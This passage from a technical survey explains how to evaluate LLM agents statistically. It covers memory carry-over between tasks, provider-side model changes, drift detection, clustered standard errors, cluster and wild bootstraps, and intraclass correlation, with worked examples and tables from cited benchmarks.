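| Full history | 58% | 1% | 6% | 50% |
| Condensed memory (average of five systems) | 41% | 0% | 15% | 33% |
| Searchable records (average of four systems) | 54% | 0% | 19% | 48% |

Memory systems helped in web search, where a session can exceed 120,000 tokens and the full history becomes hard to use. They did not help in shopping, perhaps because condensed notes leave out details that later purchases depend on. The physics figures come from only 20 chains. In group travel, every system's success rate rounded to zero.

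Agents also succeeded less often on later subtasks in a chain. He et al. suggest that small errors in the agent's understanding of the task build up from session to session. This is plausible, but later subtasks may also be harder. In web search, for example, each new subtask adds a condition that the answer must meet.

He and colleagues model the chain as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent acts without seeing the full state of the task. Similarly, an evaluator cannot tell from the agent's results what its memory contains.

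### One task after different histories

*PATH-Bench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the contents of an agent's memory matter by repeating one task, called the probe, while other tasks changed the memory in between. The probe did not update the memory, so any lasting change in its score came from the other tasks.

The researchers first had to find out which tasks help or harm which probes. They showed three models one task as a worked example before another, and they labelled the pair helpful or harmful if at least two models agreed. Each sequence then ran as follows:

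1. The agent attempts the probe with no experience from the sequence.
2. It does five helpful tasks and attempts the probe again.
3. It does 100 more tasks, with the probe returning after every 6 to 12 of them.

In one condition, 70% of the 100 tasks were helpful, and in the other, 70% were harmful. Eight agents with different memory designs, all using DeepSeek-V4-Flash, worked through 50 sequences per condition, five times each. The published averages imply these changes on programming tasks with mostly harmful histories:

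| Agent | Gain on the probe after five helpful tasks | Average gain over the later probes |
|---|---|---|
| BGE-M3 RAG (retrieves similar past attempts) | 20.0 points | 5.1 points |
| HippoRAG-v2 (also retrieves past experience) | 17.2 points | 7.0 points |
| AutoSkill (stores reusable skills) | 7.2 points | 6.7 points |

The three agents have similar results in the last column, but the first two learned far more than AutoSkill and then lost most of it, while AutoSkill kept what it learned.

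Recent tasks mattered most. In a shorter test, all eight agents scored higher on the next probe after five helpful tasks. When harmful tasks came first and helpful ones second, seven of the eight recovered. The "helpful" and "harmful" labels come from single worked examples and only roughly predict the effect on an agent's memory, since four agents improved even after five harmful tasks.

The order of tasks can also change which agent looks best. Yang and colleagues ran four agents through the same 50 tasks in two orders, with three runs of each. The agent with the best average in one order came last in the other. With so few runs, chance may explain some of the difference.

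### Backward transfer

Backward transfer measures how later memory updates change performance on earlier tasks. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is One Score Enough?*, define it for a sequence of T tasks:

BWT(t) = [1 / (T − t)] × sum, for τ from 1 to T − t, of [Acc(x_τ; M_(τ+t)) − Acc(x_τ; M_τ)]

Acc(x_τ; M) is 1 if the agent solves task τ with memory M and 0 if it fails. M_τ is the agent's memory when it first attempts task τ, and M_(τ+t) is its memory t updates later. BWT(1) therefore retests each task right after the agent stores its experience of it.

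Suppose a coding agent does three tasks. It fails task A because it misreads European dates, and it writes a note that the day comes first. Task B involves an American client, and afterwards the agent changes the note to say that the month comes first. An evaluator who retests the earlier tasks gets these results:

| Task | Empty memory, M₁ | After A, M₂ | After A and B, M₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
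| B | – | 1 | 1 |
| C | – | – | 1 |

BWT(1) = [(1 − 0) + (1 − 1)] / 2 = 0.5

BWT(2) = (0 − 0) / 1 = 0

The agent learned to do task A and then lost the ability. Its score of two out of three tasks solved when it first attempted them does not show this. BWT(2) does not show it either, because the gain and the loss cancel. Dong and colleagues therefore also measure forgetting, the best result on a task so far minus the current result. For task A, forgetting after two updates is 1 − 0 = 1.

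Forgetting is harder to interpret when results vary by chance. If memory has no effect and the agent has a 50% chance of success on every attempt, average forgetting is 25 points when the evaluator compares two results per task and 47 points when the evaluator compares five, because the best of five is usually a success. Noise also inflates both backward transfer and forgetting in *PATH-Bench*, because its backward transfer counts only rises and its forgetting counts only falls. The table of gains above uses the difference between the two, which does not have this bias.

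Dong and colleagues tested several memory systems with two models. Backward transfer, measured as BWT(1), was often below 5 points and sometimes negative, so storing a task's feedback often did little to help the agent solve that same task. Backward transfer did not grow steadily with more updates. Forgetting generally grew, though chance may account for part of the rise.

Gains during a sequence also did not always carry over to new tasks. On APIBench, a set of programming tasks, the G-Memory system raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 64.5% to 80.8% as it worked through the sequence. On separate tasks, the model scored 67.5% with the final memory and 67.8% without any.

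### Stored errors

An agent that retrieves a record of a similar task tends to copy what it did then, including its mistakes. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, compared four rules for what to store. They used three agents, which answer questions about health records, plan routes for a car, and identify attacks on a network:

| What the agent stores | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
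|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond its starting examples | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every attempt | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Attempts that a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Attempts that pass a check against the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing every attempt was worse than storing nothing new, although it gave the agents many more examples. To check whether errors were to blame, the researchers repeated the driving test with the same retrieved examples but replaced the agent's stored routes with correct ones. The agent performed better straight away, and under the rule that stores every attempt, the gap between the two runs widened as it did more tasks. The strictest storage rule needs correct answers, which users often do not have.

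Deleting a bad memory may not remove its effects. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes a loop in which a mistaken rule leads to a bad attempt, the agent records the attempt, and it later derives the same rule from that record. The researchers compared agents that kept the rules they derived with agents that discarded each rule after one use. Both kinds kept records of their attempts. After ten rounds of updates, the researchers froze the memory and tested the agents on new tasks, so testing did not change the state.

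With Llama-4-Scout, the agent that kept its rules completed 26.7% of simulated household tasks, and the one that discarded them completed 54.7%. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, a stronger model on these tasks, the figures were 92.7% and 96.0%. Keeping rules lowered the completion rate with both models, but the loop may not be the cause, since old rules may simply not fit new tasks.

### Changes by the provider

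An evaluator who restores an agent's files and memory still has no control over a model that runs on someone else's servers. Claude Code changed in three ways in spring 2026, and each change lowered its quality:

| Dates | Change |
|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning |
| 26 March to 10 April | A bug kept deleting older reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour |
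| 16 to 20 April | A new instruction to write less hurt coding quality |

None of these changes affected developers who used the models directly through Anthropic's API, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*. An evaluation of Claude Code with Opus 4.6 in February and another in late March would therefore have tested the same model in different harnesses.

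The second change shows how an evaluation can miss a latent state altogether. According to Anthropic, quoted in Willison (2026), the company meant to delete the old reasoning once, when a user returned to an idle session, but a bug deleted it again on every later turn. An evaluation that runs each session without a long pause never triggers the bug.

Anthropic reports that the problems were hard to tell from normal variation in user feedback and that its evaluations did not reproduce them at first. According to InfoQ (2026), one reason was that the test suite was too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality. A suite can also have too few tasks. With 400 independent tasks and a score near 50%, the difference between two runs has a standard error of up to 3.5 points, so one comparison would often miss a 3-point drop.

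### Telling a change from noise

Daily scores vary even when nothing important has changed. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) sent about 100 short tests to 16 hosted models on a regular schedule, daily for most models, from 17 to 31 August 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol beat GPT-5.5 on 17 August and lost to it on 23 and 26 August. No model showed a consistent rise or fall.

Chance could easily explain those swaps. The two models averaged 73% and 72%, and near that level, a single day's score on 100 tests can have a standard error of up to about 4.5 points. The daily scores alone do not show that either model changed.

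Cummins-Mburu and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% in March 2023 to 51% in June. The study compared two different versions of GPT-4, which could explain the drop. It shows the risk of reporting a model's name without its version, but it isn't evidence that a fixed version's accuracy changes over time.

*Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (Tschisgale and Wulff, 2026) gives better evidence that the performance of a fixed model version can vary. Tschisgale and Wulff gave one version of GPT-4o the same physics task ten times every three hours for about three months. About 20% of the variance in its performance came from regular patterns consistent with daily and weekly rhythms. Changing server load is a possible cause. The result supports the suspicion of Anthropic's engineers that scores depend on the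 time of day, though it comes from a single task.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, look for changes without running a benchmark. They send a model the single letter "x" and ask for one token of output, along with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These numbers vary slightly between identical requests, so a statistical test has to separate a real change from the usual variation:

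1. Collect the log probabilities from two periods and average them for each token.
2. Take the average absolute difference between the two sets of averages.
3. Shuffle the responses between the periods many times and recalculate the difference.
4. If few shuffles give a difference as large as the real one, conclude that the model or its serving has changed.

The researchers sent this request every hour to 189 hosted models from 10 providers for over four months. To avoid false alarms, they flagged a change only if the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per model per year of tracking. Of these, 34 affected models whose weights are public, which users might expect to be stable. None affected the 19 OpenAI models.

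No provider confirmed a change, although two replied that they could not share details. The method also cannot show whether a change affects accuracy. One suspected change probably came from a superficial difference in how the model's text was divided into tokens. Because the test is cheap, an evaluator can run it regularly and repeat the full evaluation only when it detects a possible change.

### Repeating trials in one state

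Two evaluations of an agent with the same name may start from different memories, harness versions or serving conditions. Suppose an agent solves 80% of tasks with the notes it built up in one week and would solve 60% with the notes from another. An evaluator who restores the first set of notes before each of 400 tasks gets a score near 80%, with a standard error of 2 points. More trials with those notes bring the estimate closer to 80%, but they don't show that the agent would score 60% with the other set.

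The small error bar is correct for that one copy of the agent. To learn how agents of this kind do after a week of work, the evaluator has to build several memories from separate histories and test each one. Wang and colleagues ran each agent with three random seeds. With Llama-4-Scout on household tasks, the scores had a standard deviation of 6.1 points when the agent kept its rules and 2.9 when it discarded them. Three runs are too few to measure the spread well, but the difference is some evidence that persistent rules can make results depend more on the agent's particular history.

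If the evaluator does not restore the agent's memory to its starting state between trials, each trial changes the state in which the next one begins. Running twenty trials this way therefore produces one sample of a twenty-trial history rather than twenty samples of the same agent.

### Two agents that write to one memory

Developers often compare two versions of an agent by sending each user request to one of them at random. If both versions use the same memory, a user may talk to version A on Monday and to version B on Tuesday, and B will read what A wrote. tianpan.co's *The Agent A/B Test Whose Variants Quietly Shared Long-Term Memory* describes how this can mislead a team. The post gives no measurements, but a simple calculation shows that shared memory can reverse the ranking of the two versions.

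Suppose that, without useful notes, A solves 60% of tasks and B solves 65%. A writes good notes, which add 12 points for whichever version reads them, while B's notes add nothing. In a shared memory, each version reads A's notes half the time:

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Each has its own memory | 72% | 65% |
| Both share one memory | 66% | 71% |
| A tested first, then B with A's notes | 72% | 77% |

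A is the better version because it does better than B when each relies on its own notes. But B wins both tests with a shared memory, since it benefits from A's notes. If the developers then replace A with B, the old notes go out of date and B's success rate falls to 65%. Testing with more requests would only make the developers more confident in the wrong choice.

The post recommends giving each version its own section of memory for each user. The evaluator can also label every memory with the version that wrote it, then count how often one version reads the other's memories. Saved answers, user profiles and document indexes need the same separation. But this separation leaves each version with only part of a user's history, so both may do worse during the test than in normal use.

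## Error bars when results come in clusters

When results within a group depend on one another, the evaluator can report the same average score but needs a different error bar. The usual correction treats each group, such as a session, as a cluster. It allows any pattern of dependence within a cluster but assumes that separate clusters are independent.

### The design effect

Take n results that each have variance v, and suppose that any two of them have correlation ρ. There are n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to ρv, so the variance of the average is

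[nv + n(n − 1)ρv] / n² = (v / n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Now suppose that the n results come from independent sessions of m tasks each. Each result then has a correlation with only m − 1 others, and the variance of the average is

(v / n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The factor in square brackets is the design effect. Dividing n by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent results that would give the same precision.

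If an agent works through 400 tasks in 10 sessions of 40, and the correlation ρ between results in the same session is 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 39 × 0.05, or 2.95. The 400 results give about as much information as 136 independent ones. At a score of 50%, the 95% interval extends 8.4 percentage points either side of the score, compared with 4.9 if the results were independent.

A correlation of 0.05 is hard to notice. If the agent solves half of all tasks, success on one task raises its chance of solving another in the same session from 50% to only 52.5%. Similar correlations occur in practice. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) examined 129 agents' results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues from 12 repositories. For a typical agent, the correlation between results on issues from the same repository was between 0.03 and 0.04.

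The table shows the 400-task example with other correlations:

| ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | 0.61 | 656 | ±3.8 points |
| 0 | 1 | 400 | ±4.9 points |
| 0.01 | 1.39 | 288 | ±5.8 points |
| 0.05 | 2.95 | 136 | ±8.4 points |
| 0.20 | 8.8 | 45 | ±14.5 points |
| 1 | 40 | 10 | ±31.0 points |

Negative correlation makes the average more precise. It can arise when tasks share a limited resource. In Switch-SWE, for example, a task that used up the session's time extensions left none for the others. With 40 tasks per session, ρ cannot fall below −1/39 (about −0.026), the value at which every session has the same score.

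Clusters can also narrow an error bar without any negative correlation. Qiu drew 40 SWE-bench issues either at random or by taking five from each of eight repositories. The second method gave slightly more stable scores, with a standard deviation 0.96 times as large, even though issues from one repository tend to succeed or fail together. Only ten repositories had at least five issues, so every draw of eight covered most of them, while a random draw could contain too many issues from an easy repository.

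### The clustered standard error

An evaluator doesn't need to estimate ρ to correct the error bar. Miller recommends the clustered standard error, a standard tool in the social sciences:

SE = sqrt(SE₀² + (1 / n²) × sum, over all pairs i ≠ j in the same cluster, of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄))

SE₀ is the ordinary standard error, sᵢ is the result on task i, and s̄ is the average. If two tasks in a session tend to land on the same side of the average, their product is usually positive and the standard error grows. The same number comes from a simpler calculation:

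1. Subtract the overall average from every result.
2. Add up these deviations within each session.
3. Square each session's total and add the squares.
4. Take the square root and divide by n.

Suppose each of the agent's ten sessions has 40 tasks, and it solves 29, 27, 24, 21, 20, 20, 19, 16, 13 and 11 of them. That makes 200 out of 400, or 20 per session on average. The session totals in step 2 are 9, 7, 4, 1, 0, 0, −1, −4, −7 and −9, and their squares add up to 294. The standard error is sqrt(294) / 400, or 4.3 percentage points, compared with an ordinary standard error of 2.5.

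Miller calculated both standard errors for Anthropic models on three question sets:

| Question set | Questions | Clusters | Clustered SE / ordinary SE | Implied effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,000 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 700 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,900 |

RACE-H also asks several questions about each passage, but only about three, compared with 16 in DROP. Scores on questions about the same passage are also more correlated in DROP. If all clusters were the same size, the ratios of clustered to unclustered standard errors would imply a within-cluster correlation (ρ) of about 0.5 for DROP and 0.1 for RACE-H.

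### The cluster bootstrap

The bootstrap estimates how much a score would vary by repeatedly drawing new samples from the results at hand. The cluster version draws whole sessions:

1. Draw ten sessions at random from the ten, allowing repeats.
2. Keep all the results of each drawn session, and count a session twice if it comes up twice.
3. Calculate the average score of this new sample.
4. Repeat several thousand times.
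5. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

Resampling single tasks instead would break up the sessions and lose the correlation within them. *ClawsBench* (2026), which tests agents on simulated office software, applies the method to repeated trials. In a pilot, trials of the same task had a correlation of 0.48, so the benchmark averages each task's trials and then resamples tasks. With five trials per task, that correlation would give a design effect of 2.9.

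For an average over equal clusters, the bootstrap gives nearly the same error bar as the clustered standard error. The bootstrap is more useful for measures whose standard error has no simple formula, such as pass^k.

### Comparing two agents

When two agents attempt the same tasks, the evaluator should analyse the difference between their results on each task. Tasks that are hard for both agents then have little effect on the comparison. The evaluator calculates the clustered standard error as before, using these differences instead of scores.

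When two agents are compared, the error bar depends on how correlated the differences between their scores are within each cluster. If some repositories are harder than others by the same amount for both agents, each agent's scores are clustered by repository, but the differences need not be. If one agent is better at Python repositories and the other at JavaScript ones, the differences can be more strongly clustered than either agent's scores. A design effect calculated from one agent's scores can therefore make the error bar of a comparison too wide or too narrow.

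Pairing can greatly narrow the interval for a change in score. On SWE-Bench Pro, the score of Muse Glimmer-30B, the model that Froger and colleagues trained, has a 95% interval of ±4.4 points in isolation and ±4.0 in continuing sessions. If the two measurements were unrelated, the interval for the change would be about ±5.9 points, but the paired interval is ±2.8.

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compares models ranked next to each other on MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. For each pair, it estimates how strongly the differences between the two models' results are correlated within a subject, and sets negative estimates to zero. The correlation was clearly positive for three pairs, which raised the number of questions needed to tell the models in each pair apart. With about 860 questions per subject, even a correlation of 0.005 gives a design effect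 of 5.3.

Whether subjects should count as clusters depends on how another run would choose its problems. Qiu treated the 35 combinations of subject and difficulty in MATH-500 as clusters. Ordinary intervals contained the true score only 58% of the time when each sample took all the problems from 12 of these combinations, but 99% of the time when every sample had the same mix of subjects and difficulties. If another run would use the same 14 subjects in the same proportions, differences between subjects add no uncertainty.

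### When there are few clusters

The clustered standard error and the cluster bootstrap learn how much sessions vary from the sessions they are given. With only a few, the estimate is poor and usually too small. Qiu measured this with GSM-Symbolic, which produces many versions of a school mathematics problem from one template by changing details such as the numbers. Every sample had 100 problems, and the correlation between versions of one template was about 0.74:

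| Templates in the sample | Standard deviation of the score | Ordinary 95% intervals that contain the true score | Cluster-bootstrap intervals that contain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.7 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 | 3.9 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 | 6.6 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 | 9.2 points | 51% | 85% |

On SWE-bench Verified, with 40 issues per sample, the cluster-bootstrap interval contained the true score 82% of the time with four repositories and 53% with two. With one repository it never did, because every bootstrap resample is a copy of the original sample, so the interval has no width.

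Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found the same weakness in simulated evaluations with 3 to 100 questions. Intervals from both ordinary and clustered standard errors contained the true score less often than they should. Both methods also give a zero-width interval when a model answers every question correctly. Bowyer and colleagues prefer a Bayesian model in which each cluster has its own success rate. This avoids impossible intervals, but with few clusters the result depends more on the evaluator's assumptions about how those rates vary.

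No fixed number of clusters is always enough. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022) write in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, a guide for economists, that 20 clusters can be enough in very favourable cases, while 200 can be too few in unfavourable ones.

The simplest remedy is to multiply the variance by G / (G − 1), where G is the number of clusters, and to replace 1.96 with the corresponding value from a t distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom, which is 2.26 for ten clusters. In the example above, this widens the interval from ±8.4 to ±10.2 points. MacKinnon and colleagues warn that the corrected interval is often still too narrow when there are few clusters.

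They recommend the wild cluster bootstrap for most regression problems, and an average score is the simplest case. To test whether the agent's true score could be 60%, the evaluator proceeds as follows:

1. Subtract 60% from every result and add up the deviations within each session.
2. Divide the average deviation by its clustered standard error.
3. Flip a coin for each session, and reverse the sign of its total if the coin shows tails.
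4. Recalculate the ratio from step 2 with the new signs.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, and reject 60% if fewer than 5% of the new ratios are further from zero than the original.

The 95% interval contains every score that this test does not reject. Each new sample includes every session exactly once, unlike in the ordinary cluster bootstrap, so it keeps the original cluster sizes.

With G sessions there are only 2^G patterns of signs, which is 1,024 for ten sessions but 32 for five. Drawing from six possible multipliers instead of two raises the number of patterns for five sessions to 7,776, but the data still come from five sessions. *Randomization Inference* (2024) notes that the proof that the method works with few clusters assumes the clusters are alike in rather restrictive ways. *Genuinely Robust Inference for Clustered Data* (2023) proves that the method can fail even with many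 clusters if their totals have infinite variance. Totals of pass-or-fail results have finite variance when sessions are limited in length, so this problem does not arise for them.

Different methods can give different results on the same data. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) uses 20 test items with 84 responses to each. In one test of compliance with harmful requests, the p-value was 0.025 with the standard method and 0.18 with a cluster bootstrap. The paper relies on 0.025 because the effect had the same sign in 99.5% of the bootstrap samples, and a few samples with almost no variation in compliance distorted the bootstrap test. That explanation is plausible, but the result is weaker evidence than one that holds under both methods.

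Another option is to take ρ from earlier evaluations. Qiu estimated it from ten agents' published SWE-bench results and used the design effect to widen the ordinary intervals for 119 other agents. The widened intervals contained the true score 94% to 95% of the time, even with issues from a single repository. Estimating ρ from three agents worked nearly as well as using ten. But ρ ranged from 0.007 to 0.073 for most agents, so a value taken from other agents can be wrong for an unusual agent. On GSM-Symbolic, the same correction worked for pass@1 but not for pass@16, where intervals from ten templates contained the true value only 76% of the time.

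### Unequal, linked and overlapping clusters

The number of clusters can be misleading when their sizes are very different. MacKinnon and colleagues liken having 25 large clusters and 15 tiny ones to having just 25 clusters, because the tiny ones barely affect the average. With only five large clusters and the same 15 tiny ones, the sample is effectively five clusters. In an extreme simulation with 201 clusters, one of which held half the data, a test that should have given a false alarm 5% of the time did so almost 50% of the time. An evaluator can check for this problem by leaving out one cluster at a time and seeing how much the score changes.

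Sessions may also depend on one another. If ten sessions run on two machines, and a slow machine lowers the score of every session it runs, the evaluator has two clusters rather than ten. The multiplier for a 95% interval then rises from 1.96 to 12.7 under the t distribution, which usually makes the interval too wide to be useful. If all the sessions read and write to the same memory, the evaluation is a single cluster.

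When sessions share something important, merging them into larger clusters is safer but leaves fewer clusters. MacKinnon and colleagues describe a cautious rule of trying each plausible grouping and using the one with the largest standard error.

Clusters overlap when each result belongs to two groups that cut across each other. Suppose every machine runs tasks from every repository. Two results can then be linked because they share a machine or because they share a repository. Two-way clustering adds the two clustered variances and subtracts the part they count twice:

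variance = variance clustered by machine + variance clustered by repository − variance clustered by machine and repository together

In the last term, two results are in the same cluster only if they share both a machine and a repository. The method needs enough machines and enough repositories, and the subtraction can make the variance estimate negative.

The 53 groups of runs in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) also overlap, because they share a pool of test cases. The paper's bootstrap draws groups and then cases within each group. This accounts for the similarity of results within a group, which the paper describes as the main source of dependence, but not for similarity across groups caused by cases that are hard in all of them.

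### Reading the intervals for continuing sessions

Froger and colleagues compare agents with and without a reset, and report a 95% bootstrap interval for each average score. According to their appendix, they resample tasks for isolated results and whole sessions for continuing ones. SWE-Bench Pro therefore has 11 clusters, one for each repository. GAIA2 has 20 sessions across two groups of tasks, so the Search group probably has about ten.

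Positive correlation within sessions should make the intervals for continuing sessions wider. On GAIA2 Search, this happened for only one of the three models:

| Model | Isolated | Continuing session |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | ±3.8 points | ±6.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | ±3.4 points | ±1.9 points |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | ±4.3 points | ±2.4 points |

Most of the narrowing in GPT-5.4's interval comes from grouping the results by session, rather than from the results becoming less variable. The model's published average, pass@5 and pass^5 imply that resampling tasks would give an interval of ±3.1 to ±3.4 points in continuing sessions too.

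Chance is one possible reason for GPT-5.4's narrow interval of ±1.9. An error bar estimated from ten equal clusters can easily be from half to 1.4 times its correct width. If GPT-5.4's results on different tasks were independent, an interval this narrow would occur about one time in 20. The study makes nine such comparisons, so one such result would not be surprising.

Negative correlation could also explain the result, but ρ would have to be about −0.04, near the lower limit of −0.07 for sessions of 16 tasks. This might happen if every simulated phone had a similar mix of easy and hard tasks. But Opus 4.6 did the same tasks in the same sessions, and its results suggest a positive correlation.

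The most likely explanation is the unit of resampling. Froger and colleagues ran each session several times, and their software may have treated every run as a separate cluster. Their scores for each SWE-Bench Pro repository make it possible to check this for three versions of Muse Glimmer. The last two columns show the approximate intervals that each method would give:

| Training | Published interval | Resampling 11 repositories | Resampling 33 runs |
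|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | ±4.0 | ±5.9 | ±3.7 |
| Single tasks, no history | ±2.9 | ±4.1 | ±2.7 |
| Seq-RL | ±3.4 | ±5.2 | ±3.3 |

The published intervals are close to those for 33 runs in all three cases. But each repository's three runs contain the same 40 issues, so they are not independent samples of software work. Resampling them separately makes the interval too narrow for a claim about other repositories. On GAIA2 Search, resampling runs separately would count about ten clusters as about 50. GPT-5.4's interval of ±1.9 points also matches what 800 fully independent trials would give at its score.

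Some intervals for the change between isolated and continuing sessions also look too narrow. On SWE-Bench Pro, Opus 4.6 lost 0.8 points, with an interval of ±0.9. Variation between trials on the same issue should alone produce an interval of about ±1.7 points if the trials were independent. With 11 clusters, chance would produce an interval as narrow as ±0.9 only about 2% of the time. The data therefore don't rule out a loss of two points or more.

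The study's largest effects remain clear under a stricter calculation. Seq-RL raised Muse Glimmer's score in continuing sessions by 16.4 points, with a gain in every repository. Calculating the gain separately for each of the 11 repositories and treating them as clusters gives an interval of about ±5.4 points, based on the t distribution.

### Shifts in the average

A wider error bar does not correct a score that is too high or too low on average. In Qiu's SWE-bench samples, choosing repositories with equal probability gave small repositories too much weight, which lowered the average score by 3 to 4 points. Drawing more samples the same way would have narrowed the error bar without removing this error.

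Carry-over can cause the same problem when an evaluator uses isolated results to predict performance in a continuing session. DeepSeek v4 Pro's isolated score on SWE-Bench Pro has an interval of 46.9% to 53.9%, but the model scored 44.3% in continuing sessions. Testing more isolated issues would narrow the interval, but it would still be an interval for the isolated score.

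## Reliability coefficients and what repeated runs can show

An evaluator can repeat trials to find out how much of the variation in results comes from differences between tasks and how much comes from chance. A reliability coefficient is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between tasks. Its value depends on what the evaluator repeated, so an effect that stays the same across all the repeats can look like a real difference.

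### How much isolated runs vary

An agent's results vary from run to run even when every trial starts after a full reset. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested 12 combinations of model, harness and temperature on the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified, running each combination ten times for a total of 60,000 trials. Depending on the combination, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation was 0.7 to 1.8 points.

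Setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce this variation. On one issue, two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 began with the same 93 tokens. One run then searched a single file and the other searched a whole directory, and only the run that searched the directory fixed the bug.

Suppose two equally good agents, one newer than the other, each run once, and their scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The newer agent will appear at least 2 points better about 17% of the time. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that an evaluator needs nine runs of each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a real 2-point difference. A 1-point difference requires 36 runs of each. These numbers apply to the same 500 issues, and claims about other issues are more uncertain.

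The published figures also allow a rough check for disturbances that affect a whole run. With the R2E-Gym harness, DeepSWE-preview had a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%, so five trials gave mixed results on 37.4% of issues. If all trials were independent, single-run scores would have a standard deviation between 1.2 and 1.5 points, and the measured value was 1.5. For Devstral-2 with another harness, the expected range was 1.0 to 1.3 points and the measured value was 1.1. Neither result suggests a strong disturbance across whole runs, but ten runs are too few to rule out one that shifts a run's score by a point or two.

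In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) found large variation between runs on scientific tasks, such as predicting how RNA folds. They gave an agent four tasks under 432 configurations, with five runs of each. In 42% of task and configuration pairs, the agent finished in some runs but not in others. The time limits of 5 to 20 minutes probably contributed.

### Splitting the variance between tasks and trials

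Milletarì and Kundu separate two sources of variation in an average score. If an agent makes N trials at each of M tasks, the variance of its average is

(σ_task² + σ_trial² / N) / M

Here σ_task² is the variance of the agent's true success rate across tasks. The trial variance, σ_trial², is the average of p(1 − p) over tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on a task. More trials reduce only the second term, while more tasks reduce both.

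The formula assumes that tasks are drawn independently and that, given each task's success rate, all trials are independent of one another. So it fails when a task's trials share a memory or when one server problem affects many tasks.

If the assumptions hold and the evaluator wants only a precise average, the best use of a fixed budget is to test as many tasks as possible. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 400 trials and a task variance five times the trial variance. Testing 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than testing ten tasks 40 times each. Measuring the agent's consistency still requires repeated trials.

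The intraclass correlation is the share of the variance that comes from tasks:

ICC = σ_task² / (σ_task² + σ_trial²)

The intraclass correlation equals 1 if an agent always or never solves each task, and 0 if its chance of success is the same on every task. It is also the correlation between two trials of the same task, as long as nothing else links them.

In Thinkingbox-Bench, every trial starts after a full reset. The averages and standard errors that Li and colleagues published imply the variances in this table:

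| Model | pass@1 | pass^20 | Task variance | Trial variance | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.82 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.47 |

Claude's average score is only 9 points higher than Kimi-K3's, but the number of tasks it solved in every one of the 20 trials is more than twice Kimi-K3's. Claude succeeds almost every time on nearly half of the tasks and fails many of the others just as consistently.

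Some of the task variance may come from grading, since a judge that makes the same mistake in every trial can raise the ICC.

Repeated trials can also show how an agent has improved. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen3.8-27B before and after reinforcement learning. Its average rose from 51.7% to 60.8% and its pass^20 also rose, but its pass@20 barely changed. Training therefore seems mainly to have made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve some of the time.

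### Can accuracy improve while the ICC falls?

Mustahsan and colleagues argue that a gain in accuracy is trustworthy only if the ICC rises too. They tested models on GAIA, a set of questions that require reasoning and tools, and on FRAMES, whose questions require facts from several documents. Each model answered each question 64 times. The table compares GPT-4o with GPT-5, both with web search. The trial variances follow from the other published figures:

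| Questions | Accuracy, GPT-4o → GPT-5 | ICC | Task variance | Trial variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA Level 1 (easiest) | 22.7% → 62.3% | 0.56 → 0.77 | 0.10 → 0.19 | 0.08 → 0.05 |
| GAIA Level 2 | 23.2% → 54.2% | 0.66 → 0.75 | 0.12 → 0.19 | 0.06 → 0.06 |
| GAIA Level 3 (hardest) | 6.6% → 44.2% | 0.30 → 0.63 | 0.02 → 0.16 | 0.04 → 0.09 |
| FRAMES | 63.5% → 77.3% | 0.74 → 0.50 | 0.17 → 0.09 | 0.06 → 0.09 |

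On GAIA Level 3, GPT-5's ICC was twice GPT-4o's because its success rate differed more between questions. GPT-4o failed almost every question, while GPT-5 solved some often and others rarely. Mustahsan and colleagues treat the higher ICC as evidence that GPT-5 is more consistent, but GPT-5's trial variance was also twice as large.

Rabanser and colleagues measure outcome consistency as 1 − 4 × σ_trial², which does not depend on how varied the tasks are. On Level 3, outcome consistency fell from about 0.83 to 0.62. GPT-4o was more consistent mainly because it failed repeatedly.

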